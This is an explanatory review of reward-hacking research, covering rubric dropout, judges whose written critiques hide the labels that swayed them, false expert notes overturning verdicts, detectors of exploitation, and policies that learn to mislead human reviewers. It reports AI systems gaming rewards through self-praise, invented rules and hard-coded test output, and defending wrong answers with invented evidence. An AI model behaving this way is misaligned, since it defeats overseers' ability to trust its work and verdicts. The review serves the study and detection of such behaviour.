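Rubric Dropout keeps the wording of the criteria but removes a random share of them from each rubric at every training step, always leaving at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores every answer in a GRPO group on the same reduced rubric so that their rewards are comparable. A policy that writes a tidy bulleted summary for every prompt to satisfy "well-organized" then earns reward for it only on the steps that keep that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

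Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 policies of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Both graded new questions with new rubrics every 20 steps. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run with the full rubric, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives that peak for each policy and the average reference scores between steps 400 and 600:

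| Policy and subject | Peak, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Late average, 30% removed | Late average, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

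The late scores improved by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Removing 60% of the criteria was tried only on the large medical policy, where it did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. Only the 4B medical policy with 50% removed had a second run, and its gain, the largest of the medical gains, disappeared. The second run averaged 23.1, no better than the full rubric. The 8B science gain is more than twice as large as that medical gain and appears at both removal rates.

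Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut after the others are removed. At a 50% removal rate, three copies of the same requirement all disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and removing whole groups, which removes all three copies half the time. Group removal scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than removing criteria individually, but the 2.8 came from the 4B medical policy, where individual removal had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

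Randomly removing criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The large science policy still lost 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Removal also can't supply a criterion that the rubric never had. In every row of the table, the peak with the full rubric is higher than the late average with any removal, so a developer who could recognise the peak would do better to stop training there. The self-internalization gap is one possible way to find the peak without a stronger judge.

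## Do a judge's written critiques reveal what swayed it?

A critique is faithful if it identifies what actually changed the verdict. Lai and colleagues measured a different property, soundness. Suppose a judge is asked which of two answers is kinder and writes that it chose one for its bullet points. That reason is unsound, but if the bullet points did decide the verdict, it is faithful, and a developer would want to know it. If the bullet points swayed the judge but it wrote about kindness instead, its critique would have passed the soundness check despite being unfaithful.

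Researchers can't directly observe what caused a verdict, so they introduce a possible cause. They attach an irrelevant label to each of two answers, such as "written in 2025" and "written in 1950", and ask the judge for a verdict and a reason. Then they swap the labels and ask again. The answers haven't changed, so if the winner changes, the labels caused it.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and the other had the 1950 label, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. On the stories, Gemini's verdicts shifted by 22 points towards whichever story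 was labelled as written by a human rather than an AI. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. GPT-4o's recency results are identical in the two studies, so the second is probably not an independent replication for that judge. The table shows the creative-writing results for three kinds of label. Shifts are in percentage points towards the first label named, and "mentioned" is the share of all reasons that referred to the label.

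| Judge | 2025 over 1950: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentioned | Human over AI: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 11 | 0% |

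A faithful judge only needs to mention the label when it decided the verdict, and the shift gives a minimum for how often that happened. If the shift is 30 points over 100 pairs, each judged twice, the winner changed in at least 30 pairs. The label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs, since without labels the judge would have had only one favourite. A faithful judge would therefore mention the label in at least 30 of its 200 reasons, or 15%. In general the minimum is half the shift, and the mention rate is below that for all 18 combinations in the table. Claude 3 Haiku should have mentioned the recency label in at least 35% of its reasons but never did.

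On the factual questions, two judges mentioned the recency label much more often. It appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons and 46% of Gemma's, well above their minimums. Mentioning the label didn't make them less biased, as their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. The rates also varied by task, and the same two judges mentioned recency in only 5% and 0% of their reasons about stories.

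### Mentioning a label without being swayed by it

Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, though that label shifted its verdicts by only three points. It never mentioned the author's age, which shifted its verdicts by 17 points, so a developer who read those reasons would have worried about ethnicity rather than age.

The shift is the difference between how often the judge chose the first answer before and after the swap, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out. This complicates the comparison, because the ethnicity label could have changed more individual verdicts than the net three-point shift shows. With 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could also be chance, so the gender results (between −6 and +4) show no clear bias.

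It is also debatable whether a critique is unfaithful when it leaves out something that influenced the judge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose the 1950 label makes a judge read an answer more sceptically, and the judge finds a real error. A critique that names the error gives the immediate reason for the verdict but omits the label that prompted the scepticism.

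*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also shows how hard such statements are to count. The researchers used a language model to find reasoning that admitted a hint's influence, then compared its findings with human labels on 100 examples. It was right on 80% of the examples, but only 36% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Errors like these could distort a rate such as 46%, but they are a poor explanation for GPT-4o's zero on recency. Even a detector that missed two thirds of the mentions should have found some of the 30 or more that a faithful judge would have made.

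The label tests have three serious limits for a developer. The judges are from 2024 and 2025. Their reasons were brief, and the prompt asked for the reason after the choice, so the reason could not have contributed to the choice. The experimenters also placed the labels outside the answers, whereas a policy can influence the judge only through the answer itself, with its length, tone or claims.

### Cues inside the text

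*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested features of the text itself and counted mentions more strictly. Its seven models decided on job, loan and university applications instead of judging answers, but they also gave a verdict with written reasoning. The researchers changed one feature of an application at a time and looked only at cases where the decision flipped. They counted a mention only if the model used the feature as a reason, not if it just repeated it from the application. They called a bias unverbalized if the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

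Two Gemma 3 models approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more loans when the application had a formal tone, but mostly didn't give tone as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same debt-to-income ratio to justify opposite decisions when one sentence about the applicant's religion changed. It called the ratio an insurmountable problem in one case and said other strengths outweighed it in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing that sentence flipped its decision. Someone who checked its reasoning against the application would find that the ratio was real, and might never suspect that something else had decided the outcome.

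The models often cited other influences, such as international experience, and Grok 4.1 Fast cited demographic ones especially often. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Training a model to reason didn't seem to reduce unverbalized biases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many on the loan task as Qwen2.5-32B, a conventional model from the same developer.

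In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) test changes closer to those a policy might make. They had five small open judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare summaries, and then padded one summary or made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. They also compared judges giving a verdict directly, considering four named criteria, and writing notes with quoted evidence before scoring. The ranges below cover the five judges. A critique "matches" if its language favours the added feature, for example by praising padding as detail.

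| Way of judging | Verdicts moved to padded summary | Critiques that match | Verdicts moved to assertive summary | Critiques that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Four named criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Evidence first | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

These critiques may contain a trace of the bias, but described as a legitimate merit, such as "more detailed." A reader who sees that phrase in many critiques might suspect that length swayed the judge, but a single such critique looks like a fair comment on a better summary. Naming the criteria made the judges easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency.

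Judges that write out the evidence before giving a verdict seem much harder to sway, but part of that advantage may come from calling more ties. When two summaries had equivalent content and no labels, these judges called a tie 82% to 94% of the time, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. A judge that calls most pairs a tie gives fewer verdicts that could be swayed. The results also have no confidence intervals.

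The study adds two useful controls to the label test. It includes a condition with no labels, which shows what the judge would have chosen anyway, and it compares critiques from cases where the label left the verdict unchanged. Tapwal and colleagues report that these critiques changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, that is a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which means the two texts' vectors are more opposite than alike. Two explanations of the same verdict should hardly ever differ that much, so the figure is doubtful.

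### Newer judges and a false expert note

Irrelevant features of an answer can still sway recent judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each of which wrote an explanation before giving its verdict. Swapping the order of the answers hardly affected them. But on questions where both answers were correct and one was clearer, padding and emotional rewrites lowered their accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of that drop may be justified, since padding makes a clear answer less clear. The researchers didn't check whether the explanations mentioned the padding or emotional language, so the results show that current judges are biased but not whether their critiques reveal it.

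*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of how newer judges explain their verdicts. Its judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Before some of the checks, the researchers added a false note saying a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

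Three language models then compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion in writing, and then given the opposite verdict. The written record could take quite different forms:

- On a database task, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records were in place, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the work.
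- On a filing task, it confirmed that all 21 files had moved, then marked the work down for "debatable placements", without citing the expert as the reason.
- On a text-editing task, it found that every requirement was met and speculated about what the reviewer had probably objected to. Its final explanation left the reviewer out and invented a requirement that the task had never stated.

The first critique is faithful, while the second obscures the cause by presenting the decision as a judgment call. The third includes the cause in its reasoning but not in its final explanation, so a developer who stored only the explanation would lose it. Brown and colleagues sorted the failures by mechanism and did not count how often the judge named the note, so we can't compare its acknowledgment rate with those of the older judges.

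A policy would have less influence over the judge than these experimenters had. The note worked best in the judge's instructions or in a closing message, and had about half the effect within the agent's own record. On four of the five datasets, it was also better at making judges reject good work than accept bad work, but a policy is rewarded for acceptance.

### What a reader can check

Even an unfaithful critique makes claims about the answer, and some of them are plainly false. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives an example of two critiques that correctly prefer the same answer. The first identifies a conversion error in the rejected answer. The second calls the rejected answer's figure of "about 5 minutes" correct and bases its preference mostly on presentation. Anyone who does the conversion can see that this claim is false and that the second judge chose the better answer by luck.

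This kind of check would have caught the verifier that supplied a missing answer and the judge that accepted rules invented by Liu and colleagues' policy. The policy had learned to write those rules without anyone planting them for a test, and the judge's reasoning showed that they had swayed it.

One possible explanation is that critiques tend to reveal exploits that make the judge believe something false, because the judge needs the false belief to justify its verdict. An exploit that appeals to a preference, such as for recent dates or a formal tone, doesn't need to appear in the critique, since the judge can always cite some other merit. The length and self-preference biases described earlier would be of this second kind. The evidence fits this pattern only loosely, since judges sometimes name a preference, as Qwen3-235B did, and sometimes don't mention deferring to a false claim, as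 on the filing task.

*PRIMEAPE* found that judges write rationales that consistently support their verdicts even when people disagree with those verdicts, so a critique's coherence doesn't show whether to trust it. Looking for signs of bias in what the judge wrote is more promising. *BiasScope* (2026) gives another language model a judge's choice, reasoning and explanation, and asks which bias, if any, caused the choice. The answer still needs to be tested, because the second model has to rely on what the judge wrote.

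Training judges to give better reasons could make those clues rarer. Stronger judges already give sounder reasons. On one of Lai and colleagues' benchmarks, the reasons behind correct verdicts were unsound 37.9% of the time for gpt-oss-120b, 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Under Lai and colleagues' training method, or the one in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a judge could earn its reward for sound reasons either by no longer being swayed by bullet points or by no longer mentioning them. This training produced better policies, which suggests that at least some of the change was real, but neither method tests whether a judge has only stopped mentioning bullet points. Swapping the formatting between two answers, before and after training, would test this.

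### In what sense an attribute vector is faithful

A fixed-attribute reward model's total is exactly the weighted sum of its listed scores, whereas a critique can leave out something that affected the judge's score.

Suppose the policy rewrites the answer about boiling water in a more confident tone, still with the wrong temperature, and its correctness score rises from 0.80 to 0.86 and its helpfulness score from 0.85 to 0.87. With the same weights as before, the total goes up by

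$$0.5 \times 0.06 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.036$$

and the list shows that five sixths of the rise came from the correctness score. That is true of the arithmetic. But the answer is no more correct than before, and what changed the score was the tone, which isn't on the list.

The vector is therefore unfaithful here by the definition used for critiques. It can show a cause only if that cause has its own column. ArmoRM has a verbosity column, so it can show that an answer has become longer, to the extent that the score tracks length. It has no column for the date on a label or the confidence of the prose, so its acknowledgment rate for those would be zero by design. A critique-writing judge could mention either one, though the older judges seldom did.

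None of these studies swapped labels on a fixed-attribute reward model. The nearest test is in Lukassen and colleagues' work on typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The researchers asked eight of these models which of two answers was better, first with a single question and then with a separate question for each of six named criteria, averaging the six probabilities. Irrelevant cues changed about 11% of verdicts in both formats, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. Emotional tone biased all eight models in both formats, but the published averages don't show which of the six criteria it affected.

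## Which form of explanation makes exploitation easier to detect?

An explanation is useful to a developer monitoring a training run if it changes once exploitation begins and shows which answers are worth reading, even if it doesn't faithfully account for every verdict.

### One run, watched three ways

Suppose a policy is learning to answer customers who want to return a faulty kettle. Its replies improve until about step 200 and then stop improving, but more and more of them end with "This reply covers every part of your question." That sentence adds 0.10 to the helpfulness score of any reply that contains it.

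| Step | Replies with the sentence | Helpfulness score | Score without the sentence's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 300 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 90% | 0.78 | 0.69 |

A monitor with a fixed-attribute reward model can plot only the third column, which rises by 0.04 every 100 steps with no sign of the exploitation. A check for correlation with length finds little because the sentence of self-praise is so short. Comparing two attributes may work better. If correctness had been rising alongside helpfulness and levels off at step 200, the gap between them is a reason to read some replies. But if the sentence raises both scores, no gap appears. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, a fall in accuracy didn't show in the total, but anyone plotting accuracy separately could see it. A monitor can't do the same for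 self-praise, because the reward model has no separate score for it.

Averages can reveal very small changes when there are enough replies. If a change moves an average by δ and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, a monitor who wants the difference between two checkpoints to exceed three standard errors needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{3\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

replies from each. With σ at 0.15, the shift of 0.01 caused by the sentence at step 200 takes 4,050 replies to detect, and the shift of 0.05 at step 300 takes only 162. A training run writes plenty of replies, so the numbers aren't the obstacle. The trouble is that real improvement moves the average in exactly the same way.

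A critique could name the exploit outright, for example by noting that "the reply confirms it has covered everything." Nobody would have had to anticipate self-praise. If a share p of replies contain the sentence and the judge mentions it in a share m of those cases, the chance of finding at least one mention in n critiques is

$$1 - (1 - pm)^n$$

At step 200, p is 0.10. If the judge mentions the sentence half the time it appears, a reader needs 59 critiques for a 95% chance of finding a mention. If the judge mentions it one time in twenty, the reader needs 598. If the judge never mentions it, as GPT-4o never mentioned the date labels that swayed it, reading more critiques won't help.

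The monitor doesn't yet know which words to search for, so it is better to have a language model read the critiques in bulk and list the reasons that appear in late ones but not in early ones. The monitor could also skip the critiques and read the replies. By step 300, half of the replies contain the sentence, so a person who reads ten will probably notice it. Liu and colleagues found the invented rules in their policy's refusals this way.

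Suppose the reward is a rubric with the criterion "States the deadline for returning the kettle." A reply gives no deadline, but the training judge marks the criterion as met and explains that the reply covers every part of the question. A second judge marks it as not met because no deadline appears. The monitor can settle the disagreement by checking the reply for a deadline.

Taken together, many such disagreements can also reveal the cause. Suppose the training judge credits the criterion in 160 of 200 replies from step 300, and the second judge rejects 40 of those credits. If the sentence appears in 36 of the 40 rejected cases but only 50 of the 120 accepted ones, it is an obvious candidate for the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate relies on the same kind of comparison, whereas their self-internalization gap can be measured without a judge.

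The second judge may not need to be good at the task. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but when it critiqued answers, a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts. However, models can agree on a wrong verdict, as when the refusing policy fooled its reference judge. If no criterion covers self-praise, two judges can also agree on every verdict while the replies become increasingly self-congratulatory.

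Once the monitor suspects the sentence, the best check is to delete it from a few hundred replies and score them again. The attribute scores would show helpfulness falling by 0.10, and the rubric would show which criteria changed from met to not met. A new critique may differ from the old one for many reasons, so it is harder to use as a measurement. Attribute scores are therefore better for measuring an exploit that someone already suspects, while critiques and criterion-level explanations are more likely to help someone notice one.

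### Dating the start of an exploit

The best test of monitoring methods uses the six CHERRL runs in which Wang and colleagues had already determined when the policy exploited a planted bias. They built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. RHDA compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a possible shortcut, and counts how often that shortcut appears at intermediate steps to narrow down when it began to spread.

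The experiments compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on several models, and with two simpler monitors. The simpler monitors examined three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Both used Qwen3.5-plus, the same model as the best version of RHDA.

| Detector | Runs with an alert | Total error against the reference step | Total error outside the reference range |
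|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 | 11 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 6 of 6 | 420 | 329 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 |
| Step-by-step monitor with total score | 3 of 6 | 300 | 255 |

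The errors are in training steps. Those for the step-by-step monitors cover only the three runs they detected. Of RHDA's 120-step error, 82 steps come from the run that rewarded a three-part format. For that run, RHDA estimated step 383, which is within the wide reference range, so the error is less serious than it looks.

The procedure mattered a great deal, since the same Qwen model found all six exploits when it could compare checkpoints but only three when it judged them one at a time. Both step-by-step monitors missed the same three runs, all on medical questions. One of those policies had learned to close with phrases such as "feel free to ask", which look harmless in a single answer and can be recognized as an exploit only from their spread. Seeing the total score didn't help.

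Comparing only the beginning and end of a run isn't enough either. In an exploratory trial with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and dated the start of an exploit to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

The detectors were worse at identifying exploits than at dating them. RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B dated the self-praise on medical questions to within one step of the reference but misidentified it as a format template. On the run that rewarded kind closing words, the Qwen3.5-plus version was seven steps off and identified the exploit as padding with commentary about the answer. Both labels were wrong, so a developer who trusted them would have fixed the wrong problem.

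People could recognise a shortcut reliably once they knew what it was. Five of the researchers used a written definition to label 120 answers as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without seeing the training step or reward. At least four of the five agreed on 84% of the answers.

RHDA and Claude Code received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. The step-by-step monitors received the policy's own reasoning and its answers, and only one of them also received the total score. No detector received a judge's critique or separate attribute scores, so this test doesn't compare the two forms of explanation. The results are still a useful baseline because answers, rubrics and total scores were enough to find all six exploits.

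The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because every run contained exploitation. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have found six out of six. Testing the detectors on the two CHERRL runs without exploitation, or on the runs with a clean reward, would have measured false alarms. RHDA also worked from completed logs, so an estimate four steps from the true onset doesn't show that it would have raised an alarm four steps into the exploit, before the later answers existed.

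### Features that nobody chose in advance

One way to avoid the gaps in a preset list is to let a reward model learn its own features and name them afterwards, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues did in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). They object that an attribute model such as ArmoRM needs expensive ratings on every dimension and still doesn't show what in the answer produced a given score.

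Their model, SARM, passes a language model's internal state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses it as a combination of a few features from a very large set. For Llama 3 8B, whose internal state at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, the set contains 65,536 features and at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where z_i is the strength of feature i in the answer and w_i is its weight. The weights come from training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4o then names each feature after reading texts that activate it. It described one feature as calculations and programming, for example, and another as ethical considerations.

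A monitor could rank the features by how much each contribution w_i z_i has grown since training began. In the kettle run, a feature for self-assessment might rank near the top even if nobody had thought to list it. But the autoencoder has to have learned such a feature, and the name GPT-4o gave it has to fit the policy's new replies as well as the benchmark texts GPT-4o read. Testing all 65,536 features for growth at the 1% level would also flag about 655 by chance even if nothing had changed, so a monitor would need a much stricter threshold.

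Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, dispense with names altogether. They first train a "Hacker" policy to exploit a reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal state. The Auditor's output A is the estimated probability that an answer is genuine. During ordinary training the policy then receives

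$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where R is the original reward and γ sets how severe the correction is. With γ at 2, an answer with a reward of 5 keeps 4.5 if A is 0.95, but only 0.45 if A is 0.3.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of exploitation. Code gaming means tricks such as writing the expected test output straight into a program.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
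|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

In the sycophancy experiment, the policy's helpfulness score was almost the same with the Auditor (78.6) as without it (79.2). An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped against the others. These results suggest that a system can catch exploitation without explaining it. But the Auditor's score, A, is a single number with no reason attached, so a developer can see which answers look suspicious without learning what is wrong with them. The Auditor also stays fixed during the policy's training, so it could miss an exploit unlike any the Hacker found.

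Developers can also check the preference data before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use learned features to find the concepts that most distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in a preference dataset. They applied this to Dolci, a widely used open dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to talk into breaking its safety rules. A developer could use these concepts to decide which extra attributes to score during training. Because the concepts come from the data, they would miss weaknesses that arise only in the reward model, which a policy may still find.

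### Do critiques help people or persuade them?

Someone has to read a critique and decide whether to believe it. The most encouraging evidence comes from code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in programs written by ChatGPT. To test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs. Other contractors, with a median of five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review but caught far fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT did.

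CriticGPT also found problems outside code, in ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless." In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted complaints they would not have made themselves.

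Critics invent faults as well as find real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, often by deleting its comments. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed flawed claims and always found something to criticise, but a human reader found that only 44 of 100 sampled reviews named the actual flaw. *RealCritic* (2025) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a critique can correctly call a solution wrong but blame the wrong step. A monitor who only counts how often critiques object would miss whether they identify the real error.

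Software developers seem to treat such feedback with caution. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. This rate doesn't show how many of the rejected suggestions were wrong.

Persuasion is a more serious problem when the text defends a bad answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and another policy to write programs. People had three minutes to check each answer or ten to check each program. Training led people to approve more of the work but barely increased how often it was correct.

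| Task and reward | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers put in at least as much effort as before, spending the same amount of time or slightly more and writing a few more tests for the programs. The policies had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed the reviewers' own tests. Policies trained on true correctness misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

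In these experiments, the persuasive text came from the policy. A judge's critique adds a second text, which usually supports the policy after successful exploitation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation. In the study, 162 people checked facts that an AI system had extracted from news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw only a model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, so they are approximate.

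| What people saw | All answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, much as plain justifications did with the model judges in Cai and colleagues' study. Because people also accepted more correct answers, overall accuracy fell only from 85.7% with the full article to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt had asked the model to justify each answer, while participants expected an independent check. This mismatch makes the test harsh but still relevant, because an exploited judge also justifies a wrong verdict.

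The form of AI help can affect how well people catch the AI's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with and without help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure and only 60.5% accurate. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Those shown search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, and did no worse than unaided people on sentences the AI got wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were significantly less accurate on those sentences.

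Showing people the AI's verdict with a confidence percentage and no reasoning also led them to follow its mistakes. This is the nearest evidence on whether attribute scores persuade their readers, and it suggests that a score like "correctness: 0.86" can mislead people even though it contains no argument. Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with more practised people. This time evidence didn't help, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help.

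*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a more favourable result for written explanations. People who saw explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and showed how it supported the verdict did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation. The safest critique for a monitor is therefore probably one that quotes the parts of the answer it relies on. Showing those quotations before the judge's conclusion might help further. In the kettle run, a judge asked to quote the return deadline would have had nothing to quote.

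### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares critiques and attribute scores on matched training runs. A fair comparison would build one reward model of each kind from the same base model and the same rated answers, then train the same starting policy separately against each, using the same prompts and GRPO settings.

The researchers would have to plant the weakness inside both reward models. CHERRL's bonus came from a separate judge, so nothing the ordinary judge wrote could reveal it. One way to plant the weakness is to alter a small share of both models' training examples so that self-praising answers receive better ratings, much as Bhalla and colleagues gave a model unwanted traits by changing its training data for 5% of prompts. The researchers would then check that both reward models overrate self-praise by about the same amount, since otherwise one policy would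 gain more by exploiting it.

Some runs should have a planted preference for length, which the attribute model would score, and others a preference for self-praise, which it would not. Runs with nothing planted are just as important, because detectors that succeed on planted biases may fail on those that arise in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe of a model's internal state that detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the errors their own policies had picked up in ordinary training.

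The monitors would include people and language models, divided at random into three groups. One group would see only the answers and total scores, another would also see the attribute scores, and the third would see critiques instead of attribute scores. All groups would receive the checkpoints in order, have the same reading time, and not know which runs had a planted weakness. A fourth group could see a rubric judge's verdicts with short explanations.

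Separate training runs will inevitably produce policies that write different answers, and one policy's exploit may be easier to see. A companion test that needs less compute would avoid this problem by having both reward models explain the answers from a single finished run. But at least one of the explanations would come from a reward model that didn't shape the policy, so neither test is enough alone.

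The main measure would be the number of steps between the start of exploitation and the first correct alarm. A monitor can always shorten that delay by raising alarms more readily, so the groups should be compared at equal false-alarm rates. This takes a fair number of clean runs. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n clean runs, its true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 39% for six runs and 10% for thirty. The researchers should also record whether each monitor named the right exploit, given how often RHDA got the date right and the name wrong.

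Attribute scores should make length exploitation much easier to detect than critiques do, because a monitor only has to look at one column. Self-praise is a harder test. Critiques would help only if they mentioned it often enough for their readers to notice it before the group that reads only answers and total scores. Otherwise, reading the answers would be a better use of that time.
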